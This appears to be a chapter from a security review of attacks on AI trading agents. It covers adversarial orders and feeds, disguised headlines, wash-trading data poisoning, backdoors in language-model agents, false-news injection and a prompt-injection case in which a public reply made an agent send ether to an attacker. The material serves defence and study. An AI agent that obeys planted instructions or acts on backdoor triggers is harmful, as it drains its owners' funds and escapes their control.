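The most accurate Ford model, a neural network, was right 36.56% of the time, compared with 33.33% for guessing. Adversarial orders reduced its accuracy by 29.34 percentage points. They required about $24,000 of capital on average and made up 0.4% of the shares in the book, while random orders worth over $2 million reduced accuracy by only 3.44 points. The attack cost under a dollar on average, because few orders were filled in so short a time. The Nvidia models lost between 1.55 and 8.09 points of accuracy. An Nvidia share then cost about $180, against $9 for Ford, and traded in lower volumes, so an attacker buying whole shares could not adjust the average finely.

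Goldblum and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the model and could see the whole minute of data in advance. Because this is unrealistic, they also tested a fixed sequence of orders prepared on a substitute model. Against one model for Ford stock, the sequence changed up to 40.46% of the eligible correct predictions to the answer the attacker wanted. The orders resembled spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them and has been banned by US law since 2010. The simulation replayed old data, so other traders could not react to the false orders as they might in a live market.

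### Altered price feeds

An attacker who controls a trading agent's data feed can manipulate the agent without placing orders. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) assumed that the attacker was a dishonest or compromised broker, or someone intercepting the broker's data. Their three neural networks read 25 minutes of prices for large US stocks and predicted whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. On data from early 2018, the predictions were right about two-thirds of the time.

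The researchers computed in advance a single pattern of changes that an attacker could add to any 25-minute stretch. The changes averaged 0.02% of the share price, or about 27 cents on a $1,100 share. With the pattern added, the models predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases, although the price rose in only half of them. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A pattern made for one network also worked on the other two over 93% of the time, probably because all three prepared their data with the same code. Traders who copy the same open-source bot could share a weakness in the same way.

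In DeFi an attacker might be able to create such a pattern with real trades. In the earlier example pool, which holds 2 million USDC, spending about 200 USDC raises the price by 0.02%. Buying the tokens and selling them back costs about 1.20 USDC in pool fees, plus network charges, and other traders have no reason to correct a price gap smaller than the fee. But Nehemya and colleagues tested only altered stock feeds, so it remains unknown whether a model trained on pool prices would be as easy to fool.

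Later studies looked at the effect on profits as well as forecasts. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) targeted agents that learn to trade stocks by trial and error. In *SAMLAF*, Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026) summarise experiments first published in 2025 on a system trading 38 stocks over a simulated two years. A small change to one stock's price data on one day lowered the final return in over 60% of the cases tested. In one example, the forecast changed only slightly, but that was enough to change a trade, which altered the money available for every later trade.

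### Altered headlines

Text gives an attacker more ways to alter it without people noticing. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes models that gave wrong stock predictions after someone quoted an influential tweet with a word or two changed.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested changes that a human reader would not see at all. Their simulated system traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. It combined a price forecast with a score for how favourable the day's headlines were, produced by FinBERT, a language model specialised in financial text. Without an attack it earned 19.22% over the 14 months. In each trial the attacker altered the headlines about one stock on one day, in one of two ways:

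- Replacing letters in the company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet meant that the system failed to match 99.1% of the headlines to the right stock. The final return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average.
- Adding unfavourable text that a web page hides from readers reversed the score of 65.6% of the headlines. The average fall was 3.18 points.

The widely quoted loss of 17.7 points comes from the worst single trial, in which the attacker altered headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. The figure appears in the paper's abstract as a cut in annual returns, but the backtest measured the return over all 14 months. An attack that swapped lookalike letters into the next day's Nvidia headlines raised the final return by 4.58 points. Because the results vary so much, an attacker who tampers with one day's headlines can expect to do some harm but cannot predict how much.

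The choice of model made a large difference. With OpenAI's o3 in place of FinBERT, lookalike letters affected only 8.3% of days and the worst loss was 2 points. With GPT-5, the worst loss was 7 points. Without an attack, o3 earned 16.8%, less than FinBERT, but a single attack with lookalike letters would on average reduce FinBERT's return to about 15.6%. An owner who expects even one such attack in 14 months would therefore do better with o3.

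Cleaning the text before the model reads it takes fewer resources than changing the model. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that turned the lookalike letters in their attacks back into ordinary ones. It stopped every attack of that kind and took less than a tenth of a second per headline, but it covers only the substitutions on its list. Of four popular libraries for collecting web text, one removed hidden text and none corrected lookalike letters by default. A DeFi agent can avoid part of the problem if it identifies tokens by contract address instead of name. Such filters don't help against plainly worded false news, which *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) treats as a separate attack.

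### Wash trading and invented histories

To poison a model, an attacker must get bad records into its training data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, classifies data poisoning by what the attacker changes. The attacker may alter the labels, which are the answers the model should learn; alter the features, which are the measurements it learns from; or add whole records to the dataset.

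Attackers can easily add records to training data in DeFi because anyone can create a token and trade it, and the ledger publishes every trade. Suppose a model learns from thousands of past token launches which early trading patterns tend to come before a price rise. An attacker launches 30 tokens and wash-trades them, trading with themselves through wallets that appear unrelated. They give each token the same distinctive burst of small purchases, then push up its price an hour later. The training software labels each launch by what its price did next, so it collects 30 examples in which the burst came before a rise. Once the model has trained on these examples, the attacker launches another token with the same burst, waits for agents to start buying, and sells to them.

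In this scheme the attacker controls both the features and the label. Wash trading a million dollars' worth of tokens in a pool with a 0.3% fee costs about $3,000, and the attacker recovers most of that if they also supplied the pool's reserves. Unlike the staged trading described earlier, which lures bots that already follow such signals, poisoning trains a model to follow a signal the attacker chooses.

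An attacker could also add made-up trades to a token's history in a public dataset or a vendor's files. A developer can detect these by comparing the data with the ledger, but this check won't catch wash trades, because they are real transactions recorded there.

Regular retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to influence the model. A model retrained every week on the latest 90 days of data will use a poisoned record about 13 times before the record is too old to be included. The attacker can watch how agents behave after each update and adjust the next batch of poisoned data. If developers start each update from the previous model instead of from scratch, the effect may also outlast the records that caused it.

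### Backdoors and the number of poisoned samples

The burst of purchases in this example is the trigger of a backdoor. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define a backdoored agent by its policy π, the rule that turns an observation o into an action:

π(o) = π†(o) if the trigger t is in o, and π\*(o) otherwise

π\* is the normal policy and π† the malicious one. The attacker creates the split by pairing the trigger with the malicious action in the training records. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so they measure only π\*.

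Enormous training sets protect large language models from poisoned data less well than developers once hoped. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models. The number of poisoned samples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

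Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and left open whether more complex behaviours need more samples. Their results therefore do not show that 250 web pages could make a trading agent empty its wallet. The researchers also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

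Boisvert and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the case of a trading agent, in which they poisoned training records of agents using tools. They fine-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters for online shop and web-browsing tasks. The attack aimed to make the agents send a user's private information to the attacker. In the shop setting, 40 poisoned records among about 4,000 had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. The poisoned agents performed their normal tasks as well as agents trained on clean data.

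Developers often have a strong model carry out tasks and then train a cheaper model on the results. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned this training data without needing access to the dataset. They planted instructions in a tool's replies, which the strong model obeyed while generating the data. The same instructions worked on 17% of the cheaper model's shop tasks before training and on all of them afterwards. A trading agent fine-tuned on recorded sessions could acquire a backdoor in the same way, one that transfers tokens instead of leaking data, but the study did not test trading.

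### Clean data that strengthens poison

Adding clean data can even create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

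Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone do not show whether German goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the hidden behaviour that the trained model picks up:

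L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants represent how strongly the training process resists linking the behaviour with the task (a) and with the trigger (c). If, for illustration, a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 0.76.

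The language experiments used two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the effect also appeared in a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues trained it to read marked digits from 0 to 4 as a 7. It then also read other marked digits as a 7 in 9.8% of cases without the matching clean data and 60.5% with it. This is relevant to forecasting models, which are also often small networks trained on numbers. The study did not test market data, but a market dataset that includes wash-traded tokens will usually contain many genuine token histories that could provide the same contrast. A developer who checks a new batch of records by training a model on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong.

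### Evidence of real thefts

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a DeFi theft to poisoned training data, but this is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. The ledger shows what an agent bought but not why, and a loss caused by poisoning can look like the result of an ordinary bad forecast. Proving the cause would require the training records and a copy of the model, which operators seldom publish. For now, the case for defending against poisoning rests on laboratory results and how easily strangers can add to public market data.

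### Checking the data and the model

A record of where each piece of training data came from, known as data provenance, exposes invented histories and lets a developer remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. For DeFi data, the developer can rebuild the trades directly from the ledger. But provenance shows only that a trade took place, not that the buyer and seller were different people. It also would not have stopped the attack through a tool's replies, because the developer's own model produced the poisoned records.

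Removing outliers, or unusual records, can catch clumsy wash trading, such as hundreds of identical trades between wallets funded by the same account, but a careful attacker can vary the amounts and timing to avoid detection. It can also remove genuine crashes, and a model that has never seen one may handle the next one badly. Automated screening of text did little better in tests by Boisvert and colleagues. The best of four screening models caught 69.3% of the poisoned web-browsing records in one experiment. More than 370 would have remained, and in another experiment about 225 were enough to give a backdoor some effect.

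Robust training tries to limit the damage from bad data. Against altered inputs, the usual method is to add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training set. When Nehemya and colleagues made these 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on clean data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. That is a large loss for a forecaster whose profit depends on being right slightly more often than chance. Against poisoning, a developer can limit how much data any one source contributes, although an attacker with many wallets can still pose as many sources. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest setting that limit as a number of records, because a fixed percentage allows more poison as the dataset grows.

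Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on a set of airline tasks and every time on web-browsing tasks. Rewarding the agent for completing tasks improved its performance but left the backdoor intact. Rewarding a trading agent for profit would probably fail in the same way, because a backdoor does not reduce profit until someone uses it.

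Developers normally test a forecasting model on a held-out period of market history, later than anything in its training data. This exposes a model that has merely memorised the past, and it can reveal poisoning that makes forecasts worse in general. It will miss a backdoor if the trigger does not appear in the test period. If the attacker was still wash trading during that period, the poisoned model will correctly predict the staged price rises and score higher than a clean one. Leaving recently created tokens out of the test reduces this risk, but the developer then won't know how the model performs on them. A developer can also run the old and new models on the same inputs before each update and investigate any token on which their decisions differ sharply.

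## False news and posts treated as evidence

An attacker can also lie to the agent in plain language, without tampering with the model or its training data. In this attack, called information injection, the agent follows its instructions correctly but acts on false information. For example, it might sell a stablecoin because a fake post claims that the issuer has stopped redeeming coins.

A trading agent never needs to obey a stranger's post, so a developer can try to defeat prompt injection by making the agent ignore any instructions it finds in posts. But the agent cannot ignore every report, because its job is to act on them. If a post says that redemptions of a stablecoin have stopped, for example, whether the agent should sell depends on whether the report is true, and nobody can determine that from the post alone.

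### A test on 15 US stocks

The most detailed measurements come from *Fake News, Real Crashes* by Wang and Saxena (October 2026). They assumed a weak attacker who can post publicly but knows nothing about the agent's prompt or model. TradeTrap, another set of tests that includes fake news, assumes the attacker has access to the operator's own system. Wang and Saxena's agent was a 130-line program built around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For one stock at a time, it received prices, technical indicators, its current position and some news, then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The researchers collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Amazon and ExxonMobil, in a simulator that used past market data.

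They first recorded the agent's decision without any false item, π⁽⁰⁾. They then added a false item to the news and ran the agent R times, with R = 10 in the main experiment. The attack success rate was

ASR = (number of runs in which π⁽ʳ⁾ ≠ π⁽⁰⁾) / R

where π⁽ʳ⁾ is the action and quantity the agent chose in run r. In 150 runs without a false item the decision never changed, so random variation in the model's answers does not explain the successes.

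The false items used five techniques:

| Technique | What the agent reads | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | One concrete event that never happened | 79.1% |
| Fake indicators | Invented readings of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| False agreement | Several sources that seem to have reached the same conclusion | 61.6% |
| Selective evidence | A few chosen indicators, presented as all that matters | 52.5% |
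| Sentiment | A vague claim that opinion on the stock has turned | 50.7% |

In a separate experiment of 990 runs, Wang and Saxena varied the kind of event. False regulatory and legal news succeeded most often, at 67%, followed by news about a company's management or insiders (64%), corporate actions such as mergers (58%), unusual market activity (54%), the wider economy (49%), and earnings and analysts' opinions (46%). General talk about a stock's prospects succeeded least often, at 26%. Good news generally worked better than bad. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while one of weak earnings changed 22%, probably because an agent that owns no shares has nothing to sell.

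Two false claims, each about 30 words long, changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. One was about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue. Because only 15 stocks were tested, the share affected across a wider range of stocks could plausibly be as low as 78%.

The success rate counts any change in the agent's decision, including one from buying to holding. In the experiment on event types, however, 87% of the successful attacks produced the trade the false item pointed to, and most of the others cancelled a planned purchase.

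Attackers who controlled the agent's decisions did not always cause the owner a loss, because the market determined what the trades earned. A false item typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power, but one such trade changed the final balance very little. In a two-month simulation on six stocks, repeated false bad news cost the owner an average of $309 on a $10,000 account. Repeated false good news left the owner $1,309 better off on average, mostly because of one stock, Micron.

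### False claims compared with planted instructions

False information succeeded in 62% of runs, averaged over the five techniques. Planted instructions, mostly familiar ones that tell a model to disregard its orders, succeeded in 14%. Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's fixed goal, because a planted instruction has to override the trading policy, while a false report supplies what the policy tells the agent to act on. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because a quarter of the planted instructions tried to misuse tools and this agent had none. Excluding those, the success rate for planted instructions rises to 16%.

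A second study found no such gap. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked a team of agents built on GPT-4.1 that traded Bitcoin and four US stocks over the first quarter of 2026. They measured how often the team switched to the trade the attacker wanted on days when it would otherwise have done something else. False stories in a tenth of the news articles caused a switch on 19% of such days when the attacker wanted the team to buy and 22% when the attacker wanted it to sell. Hidden instructions in a tenth of the social-media posts did so on 24% and 30%. For Bitcoin alone, the rates were 16% and 31% for false news, and 24% and 54% for hidden instructions.

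The 14% figure therefore applies to stock phrases used against one simple agent. It is not a reason for the owner of an agent with a wallet to worry less about planted instructions.

### Wording, reputation and the agent's position

The wording of Wang and Saxena's false claims mattered as much as their content. When they removed either the mention of an official source or the urgent wording from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the alleged event was the same. Calling a report unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60 to 80% for the claims tested. In this part of the study, they tested each claim on one stock and ran each wording only five times, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

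In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added invented articles to a collection of 17.4 million news stories and asked three forecasters, built on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to estimate the probabilities of 500 real events. In the main test, one invented article pushed 56% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line. One forecaster's estimate that Tether, the issuer of the stablecoin USDT, would be insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95% after five invented articles. A prediction market had put the chance at 9%, and Tether stayed solvent. Attributing the articles to a major news agency instead of an obscure website did not change the size of the effect.

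But the two studies changed different things. Wang and Saxena removed an official source from a very short claim. Lu and Zhang changed the publisher's name on full-length articles, which could still sound authoritative under any name. Both results fit a model that responds to how well-sourced a text sounds without checking its source.

The effect of a false item also depended on what the agent was about to do. Fake indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have waited, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because they contradicted real indicators that already favoured buying. False facts succeeded 69% of the time when the agent would have waited and 100% of the time when it was about to buy. When the agent already owned the stock, the measured success rate was zero, but only because this agent was going to sell anyway. Success also varied by stock, from 34% for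 Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. A developer who tests a defence only on an agent that would otherwise wait, or on only one or two stocks, could badly misjudge how well the defence works.

The agent did reliably check whether a story concerned the right company. When the researchers reused a story about one company in another company's news feed, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time. But in tests on three stocks, false stories about the right company succeeded every time, even with 240 other headlines in the feed. Those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim. A better test would include real reporters denying the story.

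### Larger models, labels and cautious trading

On five stocks, the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 44% against the larger GPT-4o. Fake indicators and false agreement no longer worked on GPT-4o. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the model having detected that they conflicted with the real market data. False facts still succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4o, which had no data that contradicted them.

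GPT-5, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, did no better overall, at 45%. The false facts did not affect its decisions on two stocks it did not own, but they changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions on three stocks it owned. Fake indicators also misled it more often than they misled GPT-4o, at 60%. The study did not cover the stronger models OpenAI has since released.

The same study shows how a test can make a model look safer than it is. In most experiments, the researchers put the false item at the end of the news in a block marked as adversarial. For a comparison on three stocks, they also placed it unmarked among the ordinary headlines. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was never misled by the marked item but changed its decision in 46% of runs when the item was unmarked. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 34% to 60%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini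 were misled about 70% of the time either way.

The item's position in the feed changed along with the mark, so either could have caused the difference. Real attackers do not label their posts, so the unmarked results are the ones that matter to an owner. Those results also suggest that the 62% from the main experiment, which used marked items, is too low.

Telling the agent to trade conservatively helped more than replacing the model, but only in some situations. On five stocks, false items changed 70% of decisions under an aggressive policy, 55% under a medium one and 28% under a conservative one. The conservative agent was never misled on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which it had not planned to trade. On Amazon and Tesla, which it was about to buy, it was misled 70% of the time, the same rate as under the medium policy.

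### Why the text alone is not enough

A filter that checks only the wording of each item is a limited defence, because a false report of an arrest can use the same words as a true one. Such a filter can't catch more of the convincing fakes without also blocking more real news. Removing urgent wording or named sources would not solve the problem, since real breaking news has both.

Real news is far more common than fake news in most feeds, so even a good filter can block more true reports than false ones. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 alarming reports a year and 20 are false. A filter that catches 90% of the false reports and wrongly blocks 10% of the true ones would stop 18 false reports and 98 true ones. If the agent's owner wants it to sell on bad news, missing some of those 98 could lose more money than acting on the false reports.

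Language models appear to be far less accurate than that when they have only the text. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models single paragraphs of stock-market news from 2025. GPT-4.1 had rewritten some of them to change a number, a direction, the tone or the cause of an event. Without worked examples, the best model identified the altered paragraphs with 53.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. When models also had the original paragraph, they named the type of change with 85 to 97% accuracy. This task was easier because the models already knew which paragraph was false, but the result also shows how much a trustworthy text for comparison can help.

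### Teams of agents

When several model instances share a trading decision, one might catch another's mistakes. Wang and Saxena tested three such designs, all using the same trader, on eight stocks. A single agent was misled in 75% of runs.

In the debate design, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds before the trader decided, and 74% of attacks succeeded. The analysts repeated the false story to one another until it looked like a consensus. In the chain design, a news analyst's report went to a risk evaluator and then to the trader, and 28% of attacks succeeded. Hierarchical aggregation worked best, with a 9% success rate for attacks. Three analysts examined the company, the price indicators and market sentiment separately, and an aggregator compared their reports and passed a summary to the trader. The false story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, but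 the summary contained enough doubt that the trader usually didn't act on the story.

The 9% is encouraging, but it may reflect a general reluctance to act on sudden news. The three analysts shared one news feed, so they had no independent way to confirm an arrest. If the aggregator discounts a false report for that reason, it will probably discount a true one too. Wang and Saxena checked that the design was not simply passive, but they used ordinary news, which led to a trade on only one of the eight stocks. They did not test how many true breaking stories the same team would act on, which would show whether it is reluctant to act on sudden news in general.

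Na and colleagues reached the less hopeful conclusion that no arrangement of agents is inherently robust. They compared four teams, each with a market analyst, a social-media analyst and a news analyst. One team took a majority vote, one had the analysts revise their reports after reading each other's, one passed its findings along a chain, and one sent all the reports to a central decision-maker. The table gives the success rates for false news alone, with a tenth of the articles replaced. Qwen3 is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

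| Assets, model and attacker's aim | Vote | Revision | Chain | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five, GPT-4.1, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| All five, GPT-4.1, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| All five, Qwen3, buy | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |
| All five, Qwen3, sell | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Bitcoin, GPT-4.1, buy | 8.2% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| Bitcoin, GPT-4.1, sell | 3.3% | 9.3% | 21.6% | 22.2% |
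| Bitcoin, Qwen3, buy | 25.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Bitcoin, Qwen3, sell | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Qwen3 already wanted to buy on most days, so its high rates when the attacker wanted a purchase are based on only a few days. In the votes with GPT-4.1, at least one of the two unaffected analysts already favoured buying on 44.6% of the days when false good news could have changed the outcome. On those days, the misled news analyst's vote was enough to secure a majority of the three. Hardly any analyst favoured selling, so false bad news almost never led to a vote to sell. Voting protects the owner when the unaffected analysts agree, but much less when they are split.

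Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, found more benefit from using a team of agents. They added consistently negative social-media posts about Apple to data from November 2021. The posts lowered the month's return by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points for a single agent using GPT-4o-mini, depending on the share of its social feed that was false. For a basic team with one coordinator, the reduction was 0.6 to 4.4 points.

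Two teams with more elaborate designs never lost more than 1.3 points. In one, separate coordinators argued the case for and against the stock before another combined their views. In the other, three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources, and the final one gave less weight to outliers. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, these two teams again lost little, but the basic team lost more than the single agent when three-quarters of the posts were false.

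One month of results for one stock is weak evidence, and in a falling market the same negative posts might have saved the owner money. The attack also reached only the social-media analyst; the analysts reading news and company accounts had accurate information. Someone who spreads a story widely enough will reach both the news and social-media analysts. When Na and colleagues corrupted the channels of two of the three analysts in the GPT-4.1 voting team, attacks meant to trigger a purchase succeeded 68.7% of the time, up from 44.2% with false news alone, because two votes make a majority.

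The studies disagree most sharply about central decision-making, which did best in Wang and Saxena's tests and often worst in those of Na and colleagues. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the attacks they used. In Na and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded most often against the central team in four of six comparisons, but its worst results, 56% and 62%, came when the attacker had rewritten an analyst's instructions. Against false news, it was the worst of the four teams in only one of the four comparisons covering all five assets, and by less than half a percentage point.

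The two central designs also divide the work differently, which could matter. Wang and Saxena had one agent write the summary and another decide on the trade, whereas Na and colleagues had a single agent read the reports and decide. No experiment has yet isolated the effect of the extra step, so an owner has little reason to trust a design because it has more agents or because its diagram resembles one that did well. It is more useful to ask whether any agent has evidence that the attacker could not have written.

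### Price history, provenance and independent sources

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether past prices help a trading agent resist false news. It ran an automated attack on an agent trading Bitcoin, using 60 days of data from March and April 2023. The attack program made small changes to real news, such as altering a figure or a cause, and learned from the agent's reactions which changes worked best. The altered stories made up 69% of what the agent retrieved and changed its decision on 16 of the 60 days. When the agent also received a summary of recent price movements and of what had followed similar periods in the past, the number fell to 11 days.

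This attacker needs more access than someone who can only post. The program reads the agent's decisions and returns, and it adds text to the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. It still changed 14 decisions without that added text. The agent earned 22.27% under attack and 23.50% without it, so the financial harm was small. Three other methods of generating false news changed fewer decisions, and the agent earned more under each of them than it did without an attack.

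Checking a story against past prices can expose a claim about a trend that doesn't exist. The check is much less reliable for false reports of sudden events, because true breaking news also doesn't match the price movements of an hour earlier.

Provenance, a verifiable record of who published a claim, is a more direct check. US companies must report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes the filings in its EDGAR database, so an agent could refuse to act on news of a merger until it finds the filing. A signed statement or official filing establishes only who made a claim, and a dishonest company can still make false claims in either. Requiring such a document also delays the agent's response to true stories that begin as rumours.

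Checking the publisher's name printed on a page is not enough to keep out false news. When Lu and Zhang restricted a forecaster to the 2,000 most common publishers in their collection, invented articles from unknown sites no longer had any effect. But the same articles under a listed publisher's name pushed 77% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line, as many as with no defence. The check has to use something only the real publisher controls, such as a cryptographic signature or a verified web domain.

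Confirmation from a second source helps only if the sources are independent. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting a false story into any one outlet, and two outlets check their facts separately, the chance that both carry it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second outlet copies the first, the chance is still 5%. Lu and Zhang found a similar weakness when a forecaster judged each article separately and took the median of its estimates. With one invented article, 18% of eligible forecasts crossed the 50% line, not far above the 12% that did so by chance. With five invented articles, 52% crossed it, because the method treated five articles from one attacker as five separate opinions.

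Wang and Saxena estimate that a piece of news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes. An agent that rebalances a portfolio once a day has time to wait for confirmation, but the owner of an agent built to trade on headlines has to accept either the risk of false news or losing the agent's advantage. Wang and Saxena recommend both signed statements and independent feeds, but have not tested either.

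### From stocks to tokens

None of these studies tested an agent that trades in DeFi. The closest evidence comes from Na and colleagues' tests on Bitcoin, where results often differed from those for stocks. With GPT-4.1, false bad news succeeded against the central team in 22.2% of cases for Bitcoin but no more than 8.7% for any of the four stocks. False good news succeeded against the voting team in 8.2% of cases for Bitcoin and at least 19.7% for every stock. The weakness should carry over to DeFi, since it comes from the model's inability to verify claims, whether about Apple or a token. The percentages are a poor guide, though, especially for small tokens. Na and colleagues chose assets with plentiful news coverage and caution that their findings may not represent assets with little coverage.

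Claims about a token can be harder for an agent to check than claims about a listed US company. The company has named directors, audited accounts and a legal duty to disclose major events, and reporters can ring its press office. The people behind a token may be anonymous, with no duty to report anything and no filings to search. An agent may find no official record to confirm or refute a claim that the team has signed a partnership or lost its reserves.

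Crypto news also often makes claims look independently confirmed when they are not. The research firm Chainstory examined 2,893 crypto press releases from June to November 2025 and found that more than 60% promoted projects with warning signs such as anonymous teams or exaggerated promises, according to ForkLog's *Chainstory Study Uncovers Scam Indicators in Most Crypto Press Releases*. Distribution services often guarantee that a release will appear on dozens of sites with little moderation. An agent that counts those sites as separate sources would mistake one advertisement for agreement among many sources.

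False announcements can appear on a company's official website. On 24 December 2025, someone announced a service for trading tokenised gold and silver in the name of Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC. The announcement included invented quotes from Circle's chief executive and linked to a site that asked visitors to connect their wallets. Circle confirmed that it was false. ForkLog reported that the announcement first appeared on Circle's community forum, where anyone checking only the web domain might have accepted it. An agent needs to distinguish a company's signed statements from what other people post on its site, but for many tokens no signed statements exist.

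DeFi has an advantage over the stock market because anyone can read the ledger. If someone posts that thieves have emptied a lending contract, an agent can look up the contract's balance before selling. If it knows the right addresses, it can also check whether a contract has stopped withdrawals or a founder has moved a large holding. An agent that had to confirm every such claim on the ledger would be much harder to fool with invented thefts. But the ledger cannot confirm an arrest, a lawsuit or the contents of a bank account, so false claims about a stablecoin's dollar reserves would remain a problem.

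Names identify tokens less reliably than stocks. The agent in the stock tests usually rejected news about the wrong company, but a true report about a token could lead an agent to buy a counterfeit with the same name, unless the agent identifies tokens by their contract addresses.

False news is also easier to profit from with tokens than with stocks. The attacker in the stock tests had nothing to trade with and could not benefit from the orders the false news produced. Someone who creates a token can keep most of the supply, post a false story and sell to the agents that buy in response. In a small pool, the same person can buy first to push the price up, so that recent prices appear to support the story when an agent checks them.

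## Instructions hidden in messages

If an agent can make payments, an attacker may be able to take its tokens by telling it to send them, without having to make selling them look sensible. This is called prompt injection. It is direct when the attacker sends the instruction to the agent, and indirect when the attacker puts it in something the agent will fetch, such as a token's description. Builders can reduce direct injection by restricting who may message the agent. Indirect injection requires no access to the agent, and the owner may never see the text. In the 2025 theft from the agent AIXBT, an intruder typed commands into the operator's control panel, which is account misuse rather than prompt injection.

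### Why models do not separate data from commands

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the n tokens it has so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next one:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The owner's instructions, the latest prices and a stranger's post are all in the same sequence, and nothing in the calculation records who wrote which token. Developers insert markers to show where outside text begins and ends, and train models to give that text less authority. But the markers are also tokens, and the model's response to them is a tendency learned from examples, which no separate mechanism enforces.

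Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never runs the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix and may never get one.

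*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. It bases this prediction on a long record of broken defences, but leaves open whether anyone could build a practical model that provably keeps the two separate.

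Even if an agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, it would still have to decide which instructions to follow. To withdraw money from an unfamiliar lending contract, it may have to follow steps in the contract's documentation, even though a stranger wrote them. An agent that ignored every instruction in fetched text would be safer, but it could not make such a withdrawal.

### A public reply that moved real funds

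Patlan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a reply on X can be enough to make an AI agent send cryptocurrency to an attacker. They connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and to a wallet on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have no value. The agent's job was to post and engage with replies. When one reply asked it to send 0.001 ether to an address the researchers controlled, it did. They repeated the request on the main Ethereum network, and the agent sent real ether worth a few dollars.

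The request was in plain language. Hiding the private key from the model did not help, because the add-on that made transfers did not check who had requested them, so the model had to decide whether to pay a stranger.

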